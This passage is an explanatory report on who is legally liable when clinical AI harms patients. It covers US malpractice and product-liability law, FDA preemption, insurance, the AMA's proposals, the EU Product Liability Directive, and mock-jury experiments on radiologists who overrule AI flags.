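The ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and some of it depends on unusual state law. In a wrongful death case there, a family can recover only punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the family. The software described in the opinion also applied a doctor's protocols to a list of measurements, and nothing in the opinion indicates that it used a model trained on data.

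AI products often do more than HeartWise did. A program that reports a suspected bleed on a scan has interpreted an image, so its maker could not truthfully argue, as HeartWise did, that it never analyzed anything. The court also left open a claim over inaccurate protocols, and the AI equivalent would be a badly trained model or a threshold that misses too many patients. A patient's lawyer who has read the opinion would allege this in the first complaint and hire an expert to test the software.

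The cardiologist's testimony is also relevant to bounded tools. HeartWise's program may have worked as designed on a patient for whom it was a poor choice. If a device is cleared, the patient group stated on its label would help a court decide whether the clinic had used it on an unsuitable patient. But if the maker's advertising promised more than the label allowed, the maker might be liable for harm to patients the advertising attracted.

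### Claims against a doctor, a hospital and a maker

To prove malpractice, a patient must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and by doing so caused an injury that led to losses. Following the software's advice isn't a defense if a competent doctor would have rejected it, but overriding good advice isn't automatically malpractice.

The standard can change as practice changes. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard may come to include AI, and that failing to use a well-established tool could then be unreasonable. Doctors also have duties outside malpractice law. According to an AMA paper on AI principles, a federal anti-discrimination rule requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms.

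A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and sometimes for that of independent doctors whom patients reasonably took to be its staff. Many states also allow claims over the hospital's own conduct, such as buying an unsuitable product, skipping an update, setting a bad threshold or failing to train anyone. Courts generally treat hospitals as service providers rather than sellers, so a patient usually can't hold one strictly liable for a defective device.

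The patient can sue a maker for negligence or false advertising as well as for a defective product. But product liability law developed around physical goods, and US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a program for assessing criminal defendants was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot. Neither case involved a medical device, but both sides in a medical case could cite them.

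Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The rule assumes that the doctor will understand the warning and pass on what matters. It fits poorly with an autonomous test, where no doctor interprets the data.

### Premarket approval and the right to sue

Federal law blocks, or "preempts", some of these claims. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, states may not impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court treats the duties enforced in injury lawsuits as state requirements, so preemption depends on whether the FDA has imposed specific requirements that conflict with those duties.

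In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after a wire in her pacemaker failed. The wire had reached the market through the 510(k) process. The court allowed her claims because that process had examined whether the wire was equivalent to an older one, and the FDA had not required any particular design. The court noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

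*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given it premarket approval, which allows almost no departure from the approved design and labeling. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect require a different device from the one the FDA approved, so the court barred the claims. A patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty, for example if a factory departed from the approved specifications.

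Only the few AI devices with premarket approval clearly have the protection of *Riegel*. The great majority were cleared through 510(k) and generally lack it. Whether De Novo devices have it is less certain, because their makers could argue that the special controls are specific federal requirements. Non-device software, such as a typical drug interaction checker, is not subject to any federal device requirements that could displace state law.

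Lighter review can therefore leave a maker more exposed to lawsuits. When the FDA opened the 510(k) route to software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, later makers avoided the cost of premarket approval but lost the legal defense that comes with it. Clearance may still help a maker persuade a jury that it took reasonable care.

### One missed bleed and three defendants

Suppose a man has a head scan at 1 a.m. Triage software that the FDA cleared through 510(k) does not flag it. The hospital has told its radiologists that unflagged scans can wait until 6 a.m. The radiologist who reads his scan overlooks a thin bleed, and the emergency doctor sends the man home. The bleed grows and leaves him permanently disabled.

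His malpractice claim against the radiologist would depend on whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. Experts for each side would examine the same images. The missing flag would not excuse her, because the label on such software includes a warning not to treat an unflagged scan as normal.

The hospital would have to answer for the radiologist if it employed her, and for its own rule about waiting. The FDA authorized triage software on the basis that unflagged scans would get ordinary care, but the hospital had made that care slower. The man would still have to show that an earlier reading would have helped, which is difficult because the radiologist missed the bleed anyway.

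The maker is the hardest party to hold liable. The man's lawyers would have to avoid the mistake in HeartWise and allege a fault in the software itself, since the software's task was never diagnosis. One missed bleed doesn't prove a fault if the maker disclosed on the label that the software misses one in ten. The lawyers would need evidence that a reasonable alternative design would have caught the bleed, or that the maker knew of a weakness and left it off the label. An expert would probably have to rerun the scan on the same model version to get that evidence. The maker would reply that the radiologist had the full images in front of her.

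Assume a jury values the injury at $2 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the radiologist, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the maker. The amount each pays still depends on state law and their contracts. The table treats the radiologist as an independent contractor, since an employer would normally pay her share.

| Arrangement | Radiologist | Hospital | Maker | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
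| Each pays its own share | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| The hospital has agreed to cover the maker's liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| The maker is bankrupt, and the others must cover its share in proportion | $1,250,000 | $750,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| A new law protects the radiologist and moves her share to nobody | $0 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

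The second row shows the effect of an indemnification clause, in which one party to a contract promises to pay the other's losses. The clause can protect either party. A large hospital system might get the maker to cover its liability, while a small clinic might have to accept the maker's standard terms.

Contracts may also cap what a vendor owes its customer, often at about a year's fees. If the hospital paid the whole $2 million and then sought $400,000 from the maker, a $60,000 cap would leave it $340,000 short. The patient has not signed the contract, so the cap doesn't limit his claim against the maker. A cap also doesn't limit claims by patients who take the diabetic eye test, whose maker has volunteered to accept liability.

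### What malpractice insurance covers

A US doctor's malpractice policy generally covers claims that she was negligent in treating a patient, whichever tools she used. Common limits are $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. In the third row of the table, the radiologist's share would exceed the per-claim limit by $250,000.

Many policies don't mention AI, which probably favors the radiologist in this example, since the claim is that she misread a scan. It is less clear whether such a policy would cover a doctor whose name appears on prescriptions that an AI issued without her seeing the patient. Doctronic bought separate malpractice cover for its AI in Utah.

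Malpractice policies commonly exclude liability that a doctor has taken on by contract and would not otherwise have. If a small practice agrees to cover a vendor's losses and nobody shows the clause to its insurer, the insurer may refuse to pay, and the doctors who own the practice could lose their own money.

Other kinds of insurer have started to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for several types of business policy, including the errors-and-omissions cover that software companies buy. These exclusions don't apply to doctors' malpractice policies, but they could leave an AI developer without insurance if a patient or hospital sues it.

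Timing can cause another gap. Malpractice and errors-and-omissions policies often cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A missed cancer may go undiscovered for two years, and if the developer has closed by then, its policy has probably lapsed too. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore need to require cover for claims made after a policy ends.

### The AMA's proposals

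On October 29, 2026, the AMA published its brief on dividing responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health care organizations (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Its main argument, Vaidya reported, is that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

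The association went further two weeks later. Bettelheim describes a new policy with three main demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible when they require the use of a particular AI product and it causes a harmful error.
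- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The AMA gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may have no way to check what data the software received. Shielding the doctor from liability seems fair in that case, because the maker or the hospital can fix the data feed, and the doctor could have acted with reasonable care and still been wrong.

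It is harder to apply to the radiologist who missed the bleed. She used the triage software as intended by reading the scan herself, but she misread it. A broadly worded law might protect her just because AI was involved in the patient's care. A better law would cover only harm caused by a product error that a competent doctor could not reasonably have detected. Malpractice law already provides much of that defense, so doctors might benefit more from fewer lawsuits and earlier dismissals than from different verdicts.

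The phrase "as intended" would also make records more important. A doctor who wanted the protection would have to show which product she used, on which patient and for what purpose. If the hospital required her to use it, she would want that instruction in writing.

### Replies from hospitals, developers and patients' lawyers

Hospitals agree with part of this. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, arguing that customers struggle to find flaws in a "black box". In October, provider groups told the FDA that the makers of generative AI devices are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). But the AMA would make hospitals pay for errors by tools they require. Hospitals could respond by making every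 tool officially optional while still expecting doctors to use it.

Developers point out that they do not examine the patient or control how a clinic uses their products. HeartWise told the Alabama court that its software was like an X-ray or a blood pressure monitor, a tool whose results doctors interpret with their own judgment. That comparison fits software that reports a measurement much better than software that recommends a treatment. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk.

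The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give AI developers immunity from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor used their product, provided the developers had published certain information about it. If Congress adopted both this bill and the AMA's proposed protection for doctors, a patient harmed by an undetectable error might be able to sue only the hospital.

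Patients' lawyers have a strong interest in avoiding that outcome because they are usually paid only if they win. In the Alabama case, the widow's lawyers argued that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care because it knew the clinic would rely on its reports. They compared HeartWise to a vending machine distributor in an earlier case, where the same court held that the distributor could be liable for a child's electrocution in a motel. The court rejected the comparison on the facts, but the principle behind it would help a patient who could prove that a model was faulty.

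Proof is expensive, however. Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* (2025) describes an expert report that raised concerns about who is accountable for medical AI and the limited testing of whether it works. If nobody has published independent tests, a patient's lawyer may have to pay for the first one. A lawyer might reasonably take the $2 million case above but turn down one worth $100,000.

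Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The negligence ruling in HeartWise is evidence against that view, though it depended largely on what the widow's lawyers had alleged and could prove.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles several questions that divide US courts. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and replaces a 1985 directive. Each member state must write it into national law.

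The directive defines software as a product, including AI and software that a company runs on its own servers. A maker is liable even if it wasn't careless, but the patient must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A maker can be liable for faults introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Component developers can also be liable, and these may include the company behind a foundation model. No contract can exclude or limit their liability to the injured person.

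Patients also get help with evidence. If a patient presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
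- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

Another presumption seems written with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

If the man with the missed bleed lived in Munich, his lawyers could ask the court to order the maker to disclose the model version, its test results and any log of his scan. If the maker refused, the court would presume the product was defective. From August 2028, when the AI Act's logging duty begins for medical devices, a product that could not keep the required logs might also be presumed defective because it failed to meet a safety requirement.

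He could still lose. As in the United States, a miss within the accuracy stated on the label may not count as a defect. The maker could also use the "state of the art" defense, available in most countries, by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. He would also need to show that an earlier flag would have changed his outcome.

The directive generally doesn't apply to the hospital or the radiologist. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011, under the old directive, that a French hospital was not the producer of a heated mattress that had burned a patient, though the hospital could be liable under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, including claims against users of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against European doctors and hospitals therefore still depend mostly on national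 law.

Hospitals should also check when each product reached the market. The 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software, still apply to software placed on the market before December 9, unless a later modification is substantial enough to count as a new product. Two patients injured in the same week could therefore have different rights because their hospitals bought different products.

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European model and it is uncertain how the Act applies to software. In September 2025, Britain's device regulator set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, which is due to make recommendations in 2026. Its call for evidence included a question on how responsibility should be divided among makers, healthcare organizations and individual professionals.

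## Mock juries and doctors who disagree with AI

In the example of the missed bleed, the software and the radiologist both failed. Suppose instead that the software flags the scan, but the radiologist wrongly decides there is no bleed. The patient's lawyer can then tell the jury that the software found what the radiologist missed. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues have tested how people react to this by asking them to judge invented malpractice cases.

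### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

The team published its main experiment in NEJM AI in May 2025. Cheng and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that the team recruited 1,334 US adults aged 18 to 89. One group of 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. Participants then answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

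The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff in each version:

| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
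| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors who held the radiologist liable rose by 16.6 percentage points in the bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed it, the share fell slightly in both cases, but neither decrease was statistically significant.

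Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that jurors are reluctant to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone points it out and they can see it themselves. An AI flag adds evidence from before the injury that the abnormality was detectable. Some of the extra blame is therefore reasonable, but how much depends on how often the software raises false alarms.

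### Telling jurors the error rate

In the bleed case, support for the plaintiff fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when mock jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were wrong. In the cancer case, it fell by only 5.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with roughly 136 people reading each version. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, covered the research for Axios on November 23 and reported that error rates helped the physician, but did not mention that the effect was much weaker for cancer.

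Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic when they learn that it makes mistakes, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI sound almost perfect. Participants who read the 1% figure may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a good program must have been very hard to see.

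Both figures are realistic for bleed detectors. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a detector that a British teleradiology company used. The detector raised 69 false alarms and missed 16 bleeds. The audit's figures imply that about 42% of its flags and about 1.4% of its negative results were wrong.

A patient's lawyer would say that the same software caught 86% of bleeds and correctly left 94% of the other scans unflagged, which makes a radiologist who overruled it sound reckless. The experiment tested only error rates that favor the radiologist, so it cannot show what happens when each side presents its own accurate number.

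### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026 the team published a second experiment in Nature Health. The case involved a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The patient's doctor wanted to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding worse. AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug led to irreversible brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again after seeing the flag. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the plaintiff after the single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The 53% is close to the 56.3% in the first experiment when the story did not mention AI, so the extra reading seems to have removed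 most or all of the added risk of losing the case for disagreeing with the AI.

The experiment does not show why. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. A version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's flag would separate these explanations. The researchers also did not test whether reading twice helps when the AI also misses the bleed.

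Bernstein told AJMC in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices would have to weigh the lower legal risk against the longer reading time. The extra time could be modest if radiologists reread only the flagged scans, which would be 140 of every 1,000 in the earlier head-scan example. PRAIM's safety net already alerts radiologists only after their first reading, but triage software that marks scans in the worklist shows them the flag before they open the scan.

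### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

In an earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a similar question about treatment. About 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI on her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame.

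Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
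|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All four groups gave their lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, which is unsurprising because this doctor departed from both the AI and ordinary care. The rating of the doctor who rejected the unusual dose is more informative, because this doctor gave ordinary care, which malpractice law has traditionally protected. That doctor still received no better a rating than the one who followed the AI and gave a fivefold dose, and in 2020 received a slightly worse one.

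The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points among US adults in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that the overall pattern persisted, but the penalty shrank by more than half, so it may not reliably predict how future juries will respond. Differences between the two samples could explain part of the change.

In both the radiology and chemotherapy experiments, doctors risked more blame when they rejected AI advice that would have been right. The results differ on whether agreeing with a mistaken AI protects the doctor. Agreeing made no clear difference in the radiology experiment, while Tobia and colleagues concluded that accepting standard advice reduces liability. But their experiment had no group that read about a doctor without AI, so the gap between accepting and rejecting could come entirely from extra blame for rejection. The tasks also differ,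 because a scan either shows a bleed or does not, whereas two reasonable doctors can choose different doses.

### From online answers to verdicts

The participants read a short story and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, see the scans and discuss the case for hours or days. An expert could explain why a fivefold dose is dangerous, or why a radiologist had good reason to dismiss a flag, and that explanation might matter more to jurors than the AI's recommendation. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test competing experts. They also excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, although including them did not change the main results.

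Discussion could make the effect larger or smaller. Suppose a court picks 12 jurors at random from people like those in the bleed experiment. At least seven of them would start on the plaintiff's side about 56% of the time if the story does not mention AI, and about 92% of the time if AI had found the bleed. If the initial majority usually prevails, a moderate change in individual opinions could change many verdicts. But a juror who understands false alarms might convince the rest.

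The mock jurors in the NEJM AI experiment also judged only the radiologist, while a real jury might divide fault among her, the hospital and the software's maker. Having more defendants may not help her much, since Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

Most malpractice claims settle before a verdict, but the experiments are still relevant because lawyers negotiate based on what they expect a jury to do. The results are good evidence that an AI's disagreement with a doctor can influence how people judge the doctor, though the percentages do not predict how often doctors will lose.

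### The incentive to order another test

A radiologist who sees nothing on a scan that AI has flagged doesn't know whether the flag is false. Nobody will sue her for dismissing a false flag, but if the flag is correct, she may face a jury that knows about it. Ordering another scan protects her either way, and the patient or an insurer pays for it.

Her expected legal loss from dismissing a flag is the chance that the flag is right, times the chance that a missed bleed leads to a trial, times the chance that she loses, times the award. Suppose one dismissed flag in 10 is right, one missed bleed in 50 leads to a trial, and the award is $2 million. The table uses the shares of mock jurors as a rough estimate of the chance of losing.

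| What the jury hears | Chance of losing | Expected loss per dismissed flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | $2,252 |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% | $2,916 |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | $1,952 |
| AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% | $2,116 |

The dollar amounts depend on invented numbers, and malpractice insurance would usually cover the loss. But the first row shows that the radiologist had a legal reason to order more tests even without AI. Her expected loss rises by about 30% if the jury knows about the flag, and the error rate or a second reading could cancel that increase.

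An extra test can be worthwhile. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 head scans, in which the AI products flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. They raised at most 209 false alarms, so at least one in 10 of the flags that contradicted the first radiologist was right. Another look at such a scan is good medicine and prevents some lawsuits, so AI could reduce a radiologist's total legal risk even if juries punish the remaining misses more harshly.

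The case for follow-up is weaker with chest X-rays. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* found differences between the AI's results and the radiology reports for 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. Only 47 of these differences, about one in 113, involved a clinically relevant missed finding. Some of the others arose only because a report used less specific wording. A doctor who ordered a CT scan after every difference would expose many patients to needless radiation and worry.

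### Do doctors order more tests?

Bernstein told Bettelheim that a rise in "defensive medicine", care given mainly to avoid lawsuits, was a concern, but the mock-jury experiments did not measure what doctors order.

The closest measurement comes from the chest X-ray test in which Bernstein and colleagues gave radiologists sham AI results. When the AI wrongly flagged an X-ray, the radiologists recommended unnecessary follow-up CT scans much more often. Only about a sixth of the increase depended on them believing that the hospital would keep the AI result. The rest occurred even when no record would remain, probably because the radiologists trusted the AI. The analysis covered only five radiologists and eight wrongly flagged X-rays. Nobody could sue the radiologists in the test, so fear of a lawsuit might have a larger effect in a hospital.

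Doctors worry about lawsuits. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed 10 physicians, who were unsure how AI would change the ways they protect themselves legally. The paper also cites research showing that doctors order more tests and referrals because of legal risks they often misjudge. Headlines about mock juries could therefore change medical practice even if real juries are more forgiving.

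Results from breast screening do not show the predicted increase. In MASAI, AI did not raise the false-positive rate. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected more than 1,000 safety-net warnings even though the software logged each response. But Swedish and German radiologists don't face malpractice juries, and neither study was designed to detect defensive medicine. A US hospital could look for defensive medicine by comparing how often its radiologists order follow-up scans before and after the hospital starts storing AI flags.

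### What a recorded disagreement can prove

*Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. A stored flag can help a patient prove that the radiologist had a warning, but it does not prove negligence, because competent radiologists dismiss false alarms every day. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* similarly argues that English law should not hold a doctor liable merely for declining to follow an AI's prediction, and that a court should first ask whether using the tool was lawful and clinically appropriate.

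English courts may soon have to consider such arguments. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. The article advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and not to give the recommendation itself as the reason.

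Of the 20 clinicians interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI, while two thought AI tools could help protect them by documenting the reasons for a decision.

A radiologist can usually give a specific reason for dismissing a flag. In the British audit, the reviewing radiologists recorded a reason for 64 of the 69 false alarms, most often that the patient had moved during the scan. A note such as "motion artifact, no bleed on adjacent slices" shows that the radiologist considered the warning. If the note is wrong, the patient's expert can attack it, but it is still better evidence of care than an unexplained dismissal. The mock-jury experiments did not test written reasons, so the effect of such notes on jurors is uncertain.

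To benefit from a double reading, the radiologist would need a time-stamped record of her first opinion, made before the AI result appeared. The hospital would also need the error rate for the model version and threshold it was using, measured on its own patients if possible.
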